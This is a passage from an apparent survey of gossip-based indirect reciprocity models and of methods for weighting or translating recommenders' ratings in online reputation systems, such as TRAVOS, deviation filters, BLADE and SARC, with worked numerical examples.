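An observer applies the norm using her own opinion of the recipient, which may differ from the donor's. Suppose Alice refuses to help Bob because she thinks he is bad. Charlie thinks Bob is good, so under Stern Judging he judges Alice to be bad, although she did what the norm requires. Their disagreement about Bob has become a disagreement about Alice, and it will spread to anyone who helps or refuses her. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki list three causes of such disagreements: people see different acts, make different mistakes, or apply different norms. Only the last is subjectivity, and most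 of the models leave it out by giving everyone the same norm.

*A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023) cites work by Hilbe and colleagues (2018), among others, which found that private disagreement can undermine cooperation. Under Stern Judging, cooperation collapses completely. If nobody communicates, each person in a population of discriminators ends up in good standing with half the others. Conduct then stops affecting a person's standing, because the half who think a recipient is good approve of helping, while the other half approve of refusing. Defectors therefore receive as much help as anyone else without giving any, and they take over the population.

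Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, prove that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable if people's opinions are statistically independent. If Alice can't infer Charlie's opinion of Bob from her own, she gains nothing by acting on hers, because to Charlie she seems to help at random. Her long-run payoff then changes linearly with how often she helps, so she does best by either always helping or always refusing. The one exception is a norm under which every rate of helping gives the same payoff, but such a norm can't keep other strategies from drifting in. The proof covers populations with at most two strategies, so a mixture of three or more might still be stable.

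Murase and Hilbe measure the synchronisation of opinions as the probability that Charlie thinks well of Bob, given that Alice does. This probability equals the average share of favourable opinions when opinions are independent, and 1 when reputations are public. Gossip and seeing the same events both raise it. *Dynamical Models Explaining Social Balance and Evolution of Cooperation* (2012) likewise notes that private reputations become incoherent when too few agents observe each interaction.

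Independence helped when reports were averaged, but nobody pools reports in these games. Each person acts on a single verdict, and others judge that action by their own verdicts.

### Copying a random peer

Kawakatsu and colleagues calculate how much gossip it takes to restore cooperation. In their model, everyone first observes one act by each of the others and judges it privately, with a small chance of error. Several rounds of gossip follow, and in each round every person picks a random peer for each target and adopts that peer's verdict on that target. Observation and gossip then alternate until reputations settle. People change their strategies more slowly, by imitating those who earn more.

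The mathematics is that of genetic drift, with "good" and "bad" in place of two variants of a gene. In a group of N people, the chance that two of them copy the same peer in a given round is 1/N, and if they do, they agree. Each round therefore multiplies the amount of disagreement by 1 − 1/N. After T rounds, the remaining fraction is about

e^(−τ), where τ = T/N

Kawakatsu and colleagues call τ the gossip duration. In a group of 100, a duration of 1 is 100 rounds, after which 37% of the original disagreement remains. A group of 1,000 would need 1,000 rounds to reduce disagreement to 37%.

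In another version of the gossip model, one randomly chosen person acts as the source in each gossip period, and everyone else adopts that person's verdict on a given target with probability Q. The probability that two people have both consulted the source is Q², so disagreement is multiplied by 1 − Q². Peer-to-peer gossip with a duration of 1 reduces disagreement as much as consulting the single source about 80% of the time. Gossip without a central source can therefore make a group depend on very few original observations.

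Under Stern Judging, discriminators can resist defectors once the gossip duration exceeds about 0.12, assuming the benefit is five times the cost and the error rates for assessing and carrying out actions are both 2%. This duration is equivalent to 12 rounds of gossip in a group of 100, or to consulting a single source about a third of the time. Less gossip is needed as the benefit rises, and more as either error rate rises. Even above this threshold, gossip doesn't guarantee cooperation, because a population of defectors is also stable.

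The equations also give the reputations behind this result, for a population of discriminators and a rare defector:

| Gossip duration | Share who think well of a discriminator | Share who think well of a defector | Chance that two people agree about a discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.118 (the threshold) | 56% | 45% | 56% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 30% | 72% |
| Unlimited | 96% | 6% | 100% |

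### Errors in the retelling

So far everyone has passed on verdicts correctly. Kawakatsu and colleagues also let a listener sometimes adopt the opposite of what a peer thinks. Let μ be N times the chance that a good verdict turns bad in one retelling, and ν be N times the chance that a bad verdict turns good. The total error rate is μ + ν, and the fraction of it that favours good reports is p = ν/(μ + ν). If a share r of the group starts with a favourable opinion of a target, the expected share after gossip is

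p + (r − p) × e^(−(μ + ν)τ)

Suppose 90% of a group think well of a target, the total error rate is 2.0, and a quarter of the error weight favours good reports. After one unit of gossip, the expected share is

0.25 + (0.90 − 0.25) × e^(−2) = 0.34

The target's approval has fallen from nearly universal to 34%, though the target has done nothing. With more gossip, approval approaches 25%, whatever its starting point. Individual errors can be rare. In a group of 100, these rates mean that a good verdict turns bad in 1.5% of retellings and a bad one turns good in 0.5%.

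A target who starts with 10% approval rises to 23%, and the gap between the well-regarded target and the badly regarded one shrinks from 80 percentage points to 11. If the errors had been unbiased, the two would have ended up at 55% and 45%, about the same gap. The total error rate determines how fast gossip erases the difference between targets, and the bias determines the approval level they all move toward. Random errors don't cancel out as they do in a plain average, because each one replaces a verdict and others then copy the replacement.

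Ben's report became weaker as people passed it on, but the buyer was aware that she knew little. By contrast, someone at the end of a chain of copying receives a verdict as definite as an eyewitness's and cannot tell how many times it has been passed on.

Between gossip periods, people go back to judging what they see, which repairs some of the damage from gossip. The repair is only partial under the norms in Kawakatsu's model, because an observer judges an act by her opinion of the recipient, and gossip may have distorted that opinion.

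Unbiased noise in gossip makes cooperation harder to sustain. It increases the amount of gossip a group needs, and even unlimited gossip can't fully compensate, because noise also raises the minimum benefit at which cooperation is stable. A bias towards good reports makes cooperation easier to sustain and reduces the amount of gossip needed under Stern Judging, Simple Standing and Shunning. One reason is that refusing a good recipient earns a bad mark under all three norms, so a defector's refusals count against him more often when more people are in good standing.

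The effect of negative bias depends on the social norm. Under Simple Standing and Shunning, stronger negative bias makes cooperation harder. These norms don't distinguish between justified and unjustified treatment of bad recipients, so an increase in bad reputations makes it harder to tell discriminators from defectors. Under Stern Judging, the effect also depends on the amount of noise. At a total error rate of 0.5, negative bias is harmful. At 2.0 and 3.5, Kawakatsu and colleagues find that weak negative bias hurts cooperation but strong negative bias helps it, and that cooperation can even need less gossip than it would with no errors. They attribute this to a group agreeing sooner when nearly all its errors are in the same direction.

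That last result concerns whether discriminators can hold out against defectors, not how many people receive help, so it is not a reason to favor slander. It is also hard to reconcile with Stern Judging, under which defectors too are judged good when they refuse to help someone everybody condemns.

### Agreement and accuracy

Gossip in these models helps by making people agree, but agreement does not guarantee accuracy. Suppose a target deserves a good reputation, and 90 people in a group of 100 think well of her. If they copy each other without errors for long enough, and make no new observations, they will all reach the same verdict, which will be favourable with probability 0.9 and unfavourable with probability 0.1. The average person is no more likely to be right than before, but there is now a one in ten chance that everyone is wrong together. A vote at the start would have gone 90 to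 10 in the target's favour, and repeated averaging with equal influence would have preserved that balance, but copying eliminates it.

This may not matter much for cooperation. When Alice refuses to cooperate with Bob, her reputation with Charlie is safe as long as he shares her low opinion of Bob, whether or not Bob deserves it. A false judgment that everyone shares is unjust to Bob, but the system still works. Members of the group turn against each other when only half of them accept a judgment, even if it is true.

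Accuracy can't disappear altogether. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* points out that gossip can explain cooperation only if it carries real information. In Kawakatsu's model, discriminators resist defectors only if

defectors' favourable share < (1 − c/b) × discriminators' favourable share

When the benefit is five times the cost, cooperation is stable only if the share of people who think well of a defector is less than 80% of the share who think well of a discriminator. This requirement is lenient. At the threshold duration of 0.12, where cooperation is about to become stable, a buyer who asked one random member about a defector would still get a favourable answer 45% of the time. A trust system meant to help individuals choose a seller therefore has to be more accurate than one meant only to keep a community cooperating.

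When tastes differ, copying has the same flaw as averaging, because a group can agree on a verdict that is wrong for many members.

### Choosing partners and gossip networks

Bias has a different effect when people can choose whom to deal with. Giardini and Vilone (2016), in *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network*, simulated 200 agents who formed groups and played a public goods game, in which everyone shares the proceeds whether or not they contribute. Each group had some fixed members, who used their own experience and gossip to fill the remaining places. Cooperation needed both plenty of gossip and some freedom to choose. With only one gossip phase between games, cooperation died out at every group size. Groups of 20 needed two phases, and groups of four needed five. Cooperation also died out in groups of four when every member was fixed.

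Giardini and Vilone then had listeners in the model mishear some reports. Mistaking good reports for bad ones did surprisingly little harm to cooperation. In groups of 20, cooperators still took over the whole population, and in groups of four they survived until the error rate approached one half. Mistaking bad reports for good ones did more damage, and errors in both directions did the most.

This seems to contradict Kawakatsu's finding that a bias towards good reports helps, probably because reputations serve different purposes in the two models. Kawakatsu's agents have to deal with everyone, so they need to agree on who deserves help. In Giardini and Vilone's simulation, a good reputation gets an agent into groups, and a defector who gets in benefits from the other members' contributions without contributing. Wrongly excluding a cooperator does the group little harm if others can take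 her place, though it may harm her a great deal. Online marketplaces are closer to the second case because a buyer can usually find another seller, so undeserved praise is probably more dangerous to buyers than undeserved criticism.

In one variation of Giardini and Vilone's model, agents exchanged gossip only with those they didn't think badly of. Cooperation then fell faster as groups had less freedom to choose members, because agents no longer heard the useful information that defectors had been passing on about others. However, the model left out malicious gossip, so defectors' reports contained only random errors. Defectors who lied about their rivals would be less useful to listen to.

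Kawakatsu's model assumes that everyone has the same bias and that anyone can gossip with anyone, two simplifications that matter for trust networks. Kawakatsu and colleagues suggest studying groups that speak well of their own members and badly of outsiders. Their formula gives a rough idea of what would happen if two such groups gossiped only internally. Suppose both groups see the same conduct by a target, 90% of each initially approve of her, and the total error rate stays at 2.0. If three-quarters of the error weight favours good reports in her own group and one-quarter does in the other, one unit of gossip leaves her with 77% approval in her own group and 34% in the other.

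Real networks also restrict who hears what. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* (Takács, Gross and colleagues, 2021), a review, notes that people are unlikely to pass on negative gossip to a friend of its target. The target's friends would then hear a more favorable selection of reports than strangers do, even if every report was honest. The review also describes a trade-off in network structure. In a close-knit circle, a listener can check a report with someone else who knows both parties, but contacts who don't know each other are better able to provide independent information. The review lists the effect of networks on the accuracy of reputations as an open question.

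*Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) limits gossip to neighbours within a set distance, rather than assuming that anyone can gossip with anyone. The agents learn by trial and error, form opinions from what they see, and average them with their neighbours' opinions, as in DeGroot's model. The neighbours change at every step as agents regroup or move. An agent's own reputation also affects its reward. In both of the study's games, spreading opinions more widely encouraged cooperation. In one of them, where agents harvest apples that stop growing back if overpicked, it also made behaviour more peaceful and sustainable. All the agents judge conduct by the same fixed rule, so their disagreements come from what each one sees, not from differing standards. Even so, Wu and Silva warn that sharing opinions can lead agents to agree on an inaccurate assessment.

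## Simulations of filters that discount unusual recommendations

A buyer can decide how much weight to give each report she receives. A *track-record filter* checks how well the recommender's past reports matched what the buyer later found for herself. A *deviation filter* checks how far a report differs from her own opinion or from what most other people say. Researchers often call these methods exogenous and endogenous discounting, respectively.

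A deviation filter misses someone like Karl, whom the seller paid to give the same five stars as most of the others. A track-record filter could catch him, but only after the buyer had relied on some of his reports and found them wrong.

### Learning from a recommender's record

Yu and Singh's *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management* adapts the weighted majority algorithm, a standard way of combining advice from advisers who differ in skill. An agent assessing a target asks its neighbours, who either answer or refer it to another agent, in chains of up to six referrals. Agents may report only their direct evidence, which prevents double counting. Each report takes the same form as an opinion in Jøsang's subjective logic.

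Every recommender starts with a weight of 1. The agent uses that weight to discount each report, as in subjective logic, and combines the results. After dealing with the target, it compares its own rating with the probability of good service implied by each report, and adjusts the weights:

new weight = old weight × (1 − gap/2)

If a recommender reports 0.1 for a seller whom the buyer then rates 0.9, the gap is 0.8 and the recommender keeps 60% of their weight. Three such reports would leave 22%. A recommender like Tom, who reports 0.55 where the buyer finds 0.50, keeps 97.5% of his weight each time. Weights never rise under this rule, so even an honest recommender whose ratings always differ from the buyer's by 0.1 loses half of their original weight after about 14 reports.

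Yu and Singh simulated 100 agents, 70 of whom reported honestly. Ten reported the opposite of what they thought, and twenty exaggerated slightly, half of them upwards and half downwards. The average error fell from 0.31 at the start to about 0.17 after 5,000 rounds and below 0.05 after 8,000. By round 5,000, the agents who reported opposites had an average weight of about 0.2, while honest agents' weights had hardly changed. Asking more agents made less difference, with six recommenders giving an error of 0.17 at 5,000 rounds, compared with 0.20 for one.

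Yu and Singh credit the learned weights for the improvement. But the agents also began with no opinions of one another and gained experience as the simulation ran, so part of the improvement may have come from better-informed recommenders. The method also wastes information, because it gradually removes the influence of agents who always report the opposite, though a buyer could reverse their reports and use them.

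In *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006), the buyer keeps a more detailed record. She starts with her own dealings and the beta formula, and asks others only if too little of the beta distribution lies close to her estimate. When a report arrives, she looks up similar earlier reports from the same recommender. The scale is divided into five equal bins, and two reports are similar if they fall in the same bin. She counts how many of her dealings following those earlier reports went well and builds a beta distribution from the counts. The share of that distribution inside the new report's bin is her estimate of the probability that the report is accurate.

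For example, a recommender reports seven good dealings with a seller and three bad ones, which gives a score of 0.67, in the bin from 0.6 to 0.8. The recommender has given scores in this bin ten times before, and the buyer's own dealing went well in seven of those cases. The probability that the recommender is accurate is then 0.54. It would be less than 0.01 if only two of the ten had gone well, and 0.20, the width of the bin, if the recommender were a stranger.

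The buyer then pulls the report towards the uniform distribution, which represents no information. With an accuracy of 0.54, the report's mean and standard deviation each move 46% of the way. When the buyer converts the result back into counts, the ten dealings shrink to 1.9 good and 1.0 bad. A stranger's identical report would count for less than one dealing in total. This step discounts reports most heavily when recommenders exaggerate their experience. If the same recommender claimed 700 good dealings and 300 bad ones, the buyer would count only 5.8 good and 3.4 bad.

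A track record also reveals honest errors. If sellers regularly treat a recommender better than they treat the buyer, his reports will prove too favorable for her and will count for less. A track record can't help with a single special case, such as the mechanic who takes extra care over his cousin's car.

### Dropping whoever disagrees with the majority

Teacy and colleagues compared TRAVOS with a deviation filter that Whitby and colleagues had added to the beta reputation system. Zhang (2013) describes the filter's steps in *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors*. The filter computes a seller's score from everybody's ratings. It then builds a beta distribution from each recommender's ratings of that seller and drops the recommender if the overall score falls in either extreme tail. It recalculates the score from the remaining recommenders and repeats the process until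 it drops nobody else.

The filter works badly when most reports are false. Suppose three honest customers each report nine good dealings and one bad, while five colluders each report one good and nine bad. All the reports together give the seller a score of 0.40. With a cut-off of 1% in each tail, the filter drops the honest reports and keeps the colluders' reports, and the score falls to 0.12. The honest reports alone would have given 0.88, so the filter makes the score less accurate.

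In the simulations by Teacy and colleagues, a buyer with no direct evidence judged 101 sellers from the reports of 20 recommenders. The sellers' chances of providing good service ran from 0 to 1 in equal steps, and liars reported the opposite of the truth. With liars present, TRAVOS never had a larger average error than the majority filter. It also improved as the buyer gained experience of the recommenders, while the majority filter did not, because it keeps no records. When half the recommenders lied, both methods had a smaller average error than the 0.25 that results from guessing 0.5 for every seller. When all of them lied, both did worse than guessing, though TRAVOS did less badly.

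The majority filter did slightly better in one case, when every recommender was noisy but unbiased and the buyer had interacted with each recommender fewer than ten times. Noisy but unbiased recommendations centre on the truth, so removing the outliers helps.

Recommenders take time to build a track record, and their reports can mislead the buyer in the meantime. In another experiment, half the recommenders lied and the buyer had interacted with each of them ten times. For a while, combining their reports with her own experience gave worse estimates than her experience alone. The problem disappeared with twenty interactions. Yu proposes a model that also learns how much to rely on recommenders as a group compared with direct evidence, and reports that it withstands collusion.

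### Confirmation bias

In *The Fallacy of Endogenous Discounting of Trust Recommendations*, Muller, Liu and Zhang (2015) argue that deviation filters are wrong in principle because they involve confirmation bias. This bias means accepting or rejecting evidence based on whether it fits what one already believes, regardless of its quality. A buyer shows it if she ignores warnings about a seller because he hasn't cheated her, and so does a filmgoer who ignores one bad review because nine others were good. The filmgoer can legitimately conclude that the nine good reviews outweigh the bad one, but should still take the bad one into account.

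Their proof concerns how evidence combines. Suppose a buyer has two batches of evidence about a seller. For each possible level of quality,

probability given both ∝ (probability given batch 1 × probability given batch 2) / prior probability

where the prior is the probability before any evidence, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Dividing by the prior is necessary because both batches include it. The buyer can therefore group her evidence however she likes and reach the same answer. She could even process each report alone. A single report has no others to deviate from, and the multiplication involves no check on whether reports agree. A correct calculation therefore never needs a deviation filter.

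Muller and colleagues show how a filter breaks this rule, using a model that divides quality from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins, all equally likely at first. A recommender names the correct bin half the time, and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. The filter rejects any report whose bin currently has a probability below 5%.

In their example, one batch of evidence contains a dealing of quality 0.76 and a report of 0.43. The other contains reports of 0.04, 0.07 and 0.72. Within the second batch, the two low reports agree with each other, so the filter rejects 0.72. If the buyer takes all five pieces together in the order given, her own dealing makes a very low quality implausible. The filter then rejects the two low reports and accepts 0.72. Working through the probabilities gives these results:

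| Method | Most likely quality | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, any grouping | 0.7 to 0.8 | 56% |
| Filter, all evidence together | 0.7 to 0.8 | 56% |
| Filter, two batches combined afterwards | 0.4 to 0.5 | 43% |

The evidence is identical in all three cases. With the filter, the buyer's conclusion depends on how she happened to organise it.

Filtering also makes early mistakes hard to correct. The first two recommenders are both wrong with probability 1/4, and in that case they name the same wrong bin with probability 1/9, so they agree on a wrong bin with probability 1/36. A buyer who has seen only those two reports gives that bin a probability of 90% and every other bin about 1%. Her filter then rejects every report of the correct bin and accepts only reports that repeat the mistake, each of which makes the wrong bin nine times as likely relative to the correct one. Muller and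 colleagues measured error as the inverse of the probability density at the true value, and found that it grew exponentially with the number of further reports. Without the filter, half the later reports would name the correct bin, and the buyer would usually recover after a few of them.

Another simulation measured how the filter affected earnings over 10,000 decisions on whether to deal with a seller. In 15–20% of cases, the filter rejected reports that named the correct bin. But with ten reports, users with and without the filter disagreed on fewer than about one decision in ten. The user with the filter earned slightly less than the one without it, and both earned far more than a user who ignored recommendations. The filter reduced the gain from using recommendations by roughly 15%. The loss from one bad purchase is limited, unlike the error in a probability, which can grow without limit.

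Muller and colleagues accept the premise of deviation filters, that an unusual report is more likely to be a lie, but point out that a correct calculation already allows for this. In their model, two reports for one bin and one for another give the first bin a probability of 83%. Rejecting the odd report raises that to 90%, because the report is then discounted twice. They also concede that filtering improved the beta reputation system, which had no other protection against unfair ratings. They advise designers to compare a deviation filter with better alternatives, because outperforming an unfiltered system proves little.

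Their criticism goes too far in one respect. They classify both TRAVOS and Yu and Singh's method as deviation filters, while Teacy and colleagues describe TRAVOS as the opposite, which seems the better description. TRAVOS does check how much probability lies in a bin, as the filter in Muller's model does, but it calculates that probability from the outcomes of dealings that followed the recommender's earlier reports. In Muller's own framework, a buyer can judge a recommender by comparing his reports on other sellers with her experience of them.

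### The case for deviation filters

The strongest reason to use a deviation filter is to catch collusion, but the theorem excludes it by assuming that recommenders don't coordinate outside the system. The proof also leaves out recommendations about recommenders. If ten colluders submit the same false report, a buyer who evaluates each report separately counts one lie ten times. The same overcounting happens when ten people honestly repeat a neighbour's story.

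Muller and colleagues reply that comparing reports with the majority is a poor remedy because colluders can make their reports match, and the larger their group is, the more normal its reports look. A filter that looks for suspicious agreement can also fail, since a seller could mistreat one group of customers so that their matching complaints look coordinated. Under the theorem, a buyer can separate her own experience from other people's reports even when recommenders collude, so rejecting a report because it conflicts with her experience remains a mistake. They admit that this argument doesn't rule out every deviation filter when recommenders collude, and suggest using clustering algorithms to find the colluding groups.

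But track records have weaknesses too. Zhang describes attackers who report honestly until they have earned trust, and others who abandon a discredited account and open a new one. Neither kind has a bad record to warn buyers when the lying starts. Zhang tested four published methods, including TRAVOS and the majority filter, against constant lying and these two tactics, each with and without attackers in the majority. None of the four methods withstood all six attacks.

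Most combinations that discounted reports by track record first and then filtered the rest withstood all six. This order makes sense because liars who are a majority by number may be a minority by weight after the first step, and comparing reports with the weighted majority would then no longer favour them. The result suggests that a deviation filter can be useful as a second check, even if Muller is right that it is a poor way to weigh independent evidence.

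### When the majority has different tastes

A majority of recommenders can mislead a buyer even when they are all honest. *Revisiting Public Reputation Calculation in a Personalized Trust Model*, by Cohen, Wang and Hu, gives an example with two sellers, one with cheap goods and one with high-quality goods. Three recommenders care about quality and two about price, and each has rated both sellers 64 times. The system the paper examines judges recommenders partly by how often they agree with the majority. On that measure, the three who want quality score 0.99 and the two who want cheap goods score 0.01.

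Recommendations keep sending a new buyer who wants cheap goods to the wrong seller. She makes 54 bad purchases before her own experience outweighs the majority's view. Even then, the system rates the three recommenders who want quality as more trustworthy.

Cohen and colleagues instead group recommenders by their opinions and treat one group at a time as the standard for judging the others. At first, the system chooses each group with a probability proportional to its size, here 60% and 40%. After every bad purchase, it multiplies the current group's probability by about 0.74 and adds the difference to the other group's. In 600 runs, the buyer made an average of 8.1 bad purchases and never more than 11.

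The new system is worse for buyers who share the majority's taste, who made no such mistakes under the old system but now receive about seven misleading ratings while the new one learns. If 60% of new buyers want quality and 40% want cheap goods, the average number of mistakes still falls from about 22 to about 7. The average could rise if the minority were very small, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their method won't reduce total errors in every market.

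The method worked poorly when each seller had a 20% chance of giving the opposite of its usual service. Because it punished groups for bad purchases but never rewarded them for good ones, its trust in the recommenders kept swinging. Cohen and colleagues fixed this by always following the most probable group, rewarding it for good purchases, and making smaller adjustments as the buyer came to rely on its own experience. Under these conditions, the original method led to an average of 80 bad purchases, while the revised one led to no more than about 45 in any run.

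This approach should also work against a lying majority, because the buyer's own purchases determine which group she follows. In effect, it keeps a track record for each group, which builds up faster than one for each person. But the buyer has to tolerate several bad purchases, so the approach would suit someone ordering groceries better than someone choosing a surgeon.

### Honest agents mistaken for colluders

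Clustering can also reduce false accusations against honest agents. *Using Trust and Reputation for Detecting Groups of Colluded Agents* (Cotronei, Giuffrè and colleagues, 2024) addresses a problem with EigenTrust, which scores agents by the trust that flows to them through the network. When several groups collude at once, EigenTrust can't easily tell colluders from honest agents whose mediocre service earns them low scores.

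Their algorithm first groups agents who trust each other highly and about equally. It then calculates each group's average reputation, removes any group below a set threshold, and recalculates the scores of those who remain. It repeats this until every remaining group is above the threshold. In an example with eight agents in four pairs and a threshold of 0.11, only agents 5 and 6 start below the threshold, with an average of 0.06. They had given high trust to agents 3 and 4, whose average drops from 0.12 to 0.10 once 5 and 6 are removed, so the algorithm removes 3 and 4 too.

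In a simulated network of 10,000 agents, a quarter of them colluders, 97% of the agents the new method flagged were colluders, compared with 77% for the researchers' earlier version of EigenTrust. If both methods caught every colluder, the earlier version would wrongly flag about 750 honest agents and the new method about 80. The earlier version did much worse when colluders were rarer. In its worst result, only 15% of the agents it flagged were colluders, or more than five honest agents for each colluder. The new method's lowest figure in the large network was 89%, but it took about 1,700 seconds to run, compared with just over 100 for the earlier version.

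These results come from simulations in which colluders behave as the algorithm expects. Cotronei and colleagues define colluders as a group whose members give each other high trust but receive low trust from everyone else. The two recommenders who wanted cheap goods in Cohen's example could easily fit that definition, since they agree with each other and the majority thinks little of their judgement. An administrator also has to set the threshold by hand, which determines how unpopular an honest group can be before the system removes it.

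### Penalties for endorsers

Most of these filters act on the person who made a report. *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2026) presents RepuLink, a model that also penalizes the people who vouched for a badly behaved agent. It keeps endorsements separate from feedback on actual dealings. When an agent receives bad feedback, its endorsers lose reputation, and so do the people who endorsed them, with the penalty shrinking at each step. Good feedback rewards the same chain of endorsers.

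For example, Ana endorses only Ben, Ben endorses only one seller, and half the penalty passes to the endorser at each step. If complaints about the seller produce a penalty signal of 0.8, Ben's penalty is 0.4 and Ana's is 0.2. Ben now has a reason to hesitate before excusing the seller's failures, and Ana has a reason to be careful about recommending Ben.

A small simulation isolated the effect of an agent's endorsements on its own displayed score. Three agents each had a 60% chance of receiving good feedback and differed only in whom they endorsed. After 30 rounds, the one that endorsed a well-behaved agent had a displayed score of about 0.87, and the one that endorsed a badly behaved agent had about 0.60. The third, the control, endorsed nobody.

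Wu and Konstantinidis also tested RepuLink on ratings from two Bitcoin trading sites. They measured how often it ranked a user with a high reputation above one with a low reputation, where guessing would be right half the time. RepuLink scored 0.83 and 0.84, against 0.75 and 0.74 for the best of five older methods on each site. This test used only feedback on dealings, so it didn't measure whether penalising endorsers helps. The Bitcoin data contain no endorsements, so for the full test they took endorsements from the trust links on Epinions. RepuLink then scored 0.81 and 0.85, against 0.73 and 0.77 for the best alternatives. Wu and Konstantinidis also used ratings and endorsement counts to decide which users had high or low reputations, so the test had no independent measure of who deserved trust.

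Penalties alone changed most users' ranks very little, while rewards alone reordered the whole list. These changes don't show that the new ranks are more accurate.

The formulas also work poorly for sellers with many sales, because endorsers' penalties and rewards depend on the total amount of bad and good feedback and level off at the same maximum. With enough sales, an endorser's penalty and reward would nearly cancel out, whether the seller disappointed 2% of customers or 40%. Differences in taste could also hurt honest endorsers. Someone who endorsed a seller of cheap goods would lose reputation whenever buyers who wanted quality complained, and could avoid the penalty by endorsing only sellers whom almost everyone likes.

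## Simulations of methods that adjust for differing tastes

A filter can only give a recommender more weight or less. That doesn't help when a recommender's ratings are reliable but follow a different standard. Suppose A and B have both bought from the same five sellers:

| | Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Seller 3 | Seller 4 | Seller 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's rating | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| A's rating | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

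B rates each of these five sellers exactly one star higher than A does, so a 4 from B is equivalent to a 3 from A. If A subtracts the extra star, B's ratings are an excellent guide to sellers A hasn't tried. Yet a deviation filter might discard B altogether, and Yu and Singh's rule, which shrinks a recommender's weight after every mismatch, would cut B's weight to about half after the five sellers.

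A fixed shift can also produce large errors. Suppose A cares only about price and B only about speed. The same ten ratings would result if each of the five sellers happened to be one star better on speed than on price. A sixth seller is cheap but slow. B gives it 2, so A subtracts a star and expects a 1, but A would have given it 5. A can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right, and needs to know what B's ratings were based on.

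In *Why does trust need aligning?*, Koster makes this objection to an early model by Abdul-Rahman and Hailes, which averages the past differences between two agents into one numerical correction. Koster adds that if a filter wrongly classifies an honest agent as a liar and other agents learn of this, the agent's reputation may suffer.

### Working backwards from a rating

*Bayesian Reputation Modeling in E-Marketplaces Sensitive to Subjectivity, Deception and Change* (Regan, Poupart and Cohen, 2006) presents BLADE, a method that tries to recover the facts behind a rating. The buyer estimates how often each seller delivers on time, sends goods in good condition, and so on. At the same time, she estimates each recommender's *evaluation function*, the chance that the recommender gives a certain rating after a certain kind of service. She keeps running counts for both, much as in the beta formula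 but with room for more than two outcomes. Her own purchases update the seller counts, and a recommender's ratings of sellers she already knows update the counts for that recommender.

In one example, a buyer has bought from a seller ten times, and the seller was on time nine times. A recommender reports being unsatisfied with that seller nine times out of ten, but satisfied nine times out of ten with a second seller, whom the buyer doesn't know. The buyer concludes that the second seller is usually late.

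Suppose she now believes that the recommender is satisfied with 10% of on-time deliveries. She has seen few of his ratings for late ones, so she puts that figure at 50%. If the new seller's delivery was equally likely to be late or on time, then by Bayes' rule a single "satisfied" from him raises the probability that it was late to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83.

The buyer doesn't need to know why the recommender rates this way. He may be lying, or he may care about the condition of the goods, which happened to be worse from the punctual seller. Regan and colleagues count not needing to know as a strength, and it is one if he lies consistently. But if he is honest and has different priorities, his satisfaction signals lateness only while late sellers happen to pack well. A seller who is both punctual and careful would please him, and the buyer would wrongly expect late deliveries. She could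 avoid this mistake by tracking condition as well as timing, if she knew condition mattered to him.

Random ratings do no harm because they don't change how likely the buyer thinks each kind of service is. A recommender who rates everyone consistently except one friend is more dangerous, since the buyer interprets the false report with full confidence. Regan and colleagues rely on other recommenders to outweigh the false report.

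The BLADE simulation had 20 recommenders, 11 sellers the buyer knew and 11 she didn't. As the share of lying recommenders rose from none to all, BLADE's average error stayed the same, while the errors of TRAVOS and the majority filter grew. When recommenders were noisy instead, all three methods got worse by about the same amount. But each seller had only one property, and the recommenders in the lying test reported either that property or its opposite. Honest recommenders didn't differ in taste, so the simulation tested whether BLADE can decode lies but not whether it can handle subjectivity.

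### Comparing notes on shared dealings

In Koster's proposal, called *trust alignment*, the two agents work out together how to translate B's ratings into A's. They pick dealings that both observed. B sends its rating with a factual description, such as "2, delivery took two weeks, half the usual price". A works out its own rating of the same dealing, perhaps 5, and stores both ratings with the description. A looks for general rules across many such cases, for example that B's low rating of a slow seller should become a high one if the seller was cheap. A can then translate B's ratings of dealings that A never saw.

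The descriptions have to use terms that mean the same thing to both agents. Koster's example is someone who distrusts Alice because the car she sold was a "lemon". What counts as a lemon may be as much a matter of opinion as whether to trust Alice, so the speaker has to keep explaining until only facts are left. The speaker could send only the facts and let the listener judge, but the listener would need all the relevant facts, and the speaker may not have them or may want to keep some private.

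*An Interaction-oriented Model of Trust Alignment* (Koster and Schorlemmer, 2009) describes a proof of concept that learns the rules by induction. Koster admits that such a program depends heavily on background knowledge supplied by hand. Without that knowledge, the program may miss the right rule or take far too long to find it. Koster's position paper reports no measurements, so it does not show how many shared dealings two agents would need.

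That number matters, because in a marketplace with thousands of sellers, two customers may have no seller in common. BLADE has the same difficulty.

### Converting a rating attribute by attribute

In *A Subjectivity Alignment Approach for Effective Reputation Computation*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues present SARC, a method that does not need shared sellers. It separates two differences in taste. People may judge the same fact differently, as when $1,500 seems expensive to one buyer and reasonable to another. They may also weight price, speed and other attributes differently in their overall ratings.

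At the start, every buyer rates a few purchases from any sellers and adds a detailed review listing facts such as price and delivery time. A program acting for the buyer learns which prices and delivery times usually go with each rating she gives, and shares this with other buyers' programs. After that, she only has to post ratings.

When B posts a 4, A's program takes one attribute at a time. It works back from B's 4 to the likely delivery time, then forward to the rating A would give that delivery time. It keeps the most probable answer, along with that answer's probability, which serves as a measure of confidence. It does the same for price and the rest. The last step combines the answers according to A's own priorities, which the program has learned by fitting A's past ratings to the facts in A's reviews:

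converted rating = sum of (rating × confidence × importance) / sum of (confidence × importance)

Suppose B cares about speed and barely notices price, while price matters three times as much as speed to A:

| Attribute | A's likely rating, given B's 4 | Confidence | Importance to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery speed | 5 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Price | 2 | 0.55 | 3 |

The converted rating is (3.5 + 3.3)/(0.70 + 1.65), or about 2.9. Most of the weight is on the price figure, which is little better than a random guess. If the seller is cheap and fast, A would have given it 5. B's rating contained no information about price, so no conversion can recover it. A would do better to ask B for the price or find a recommender who pays attention to it.

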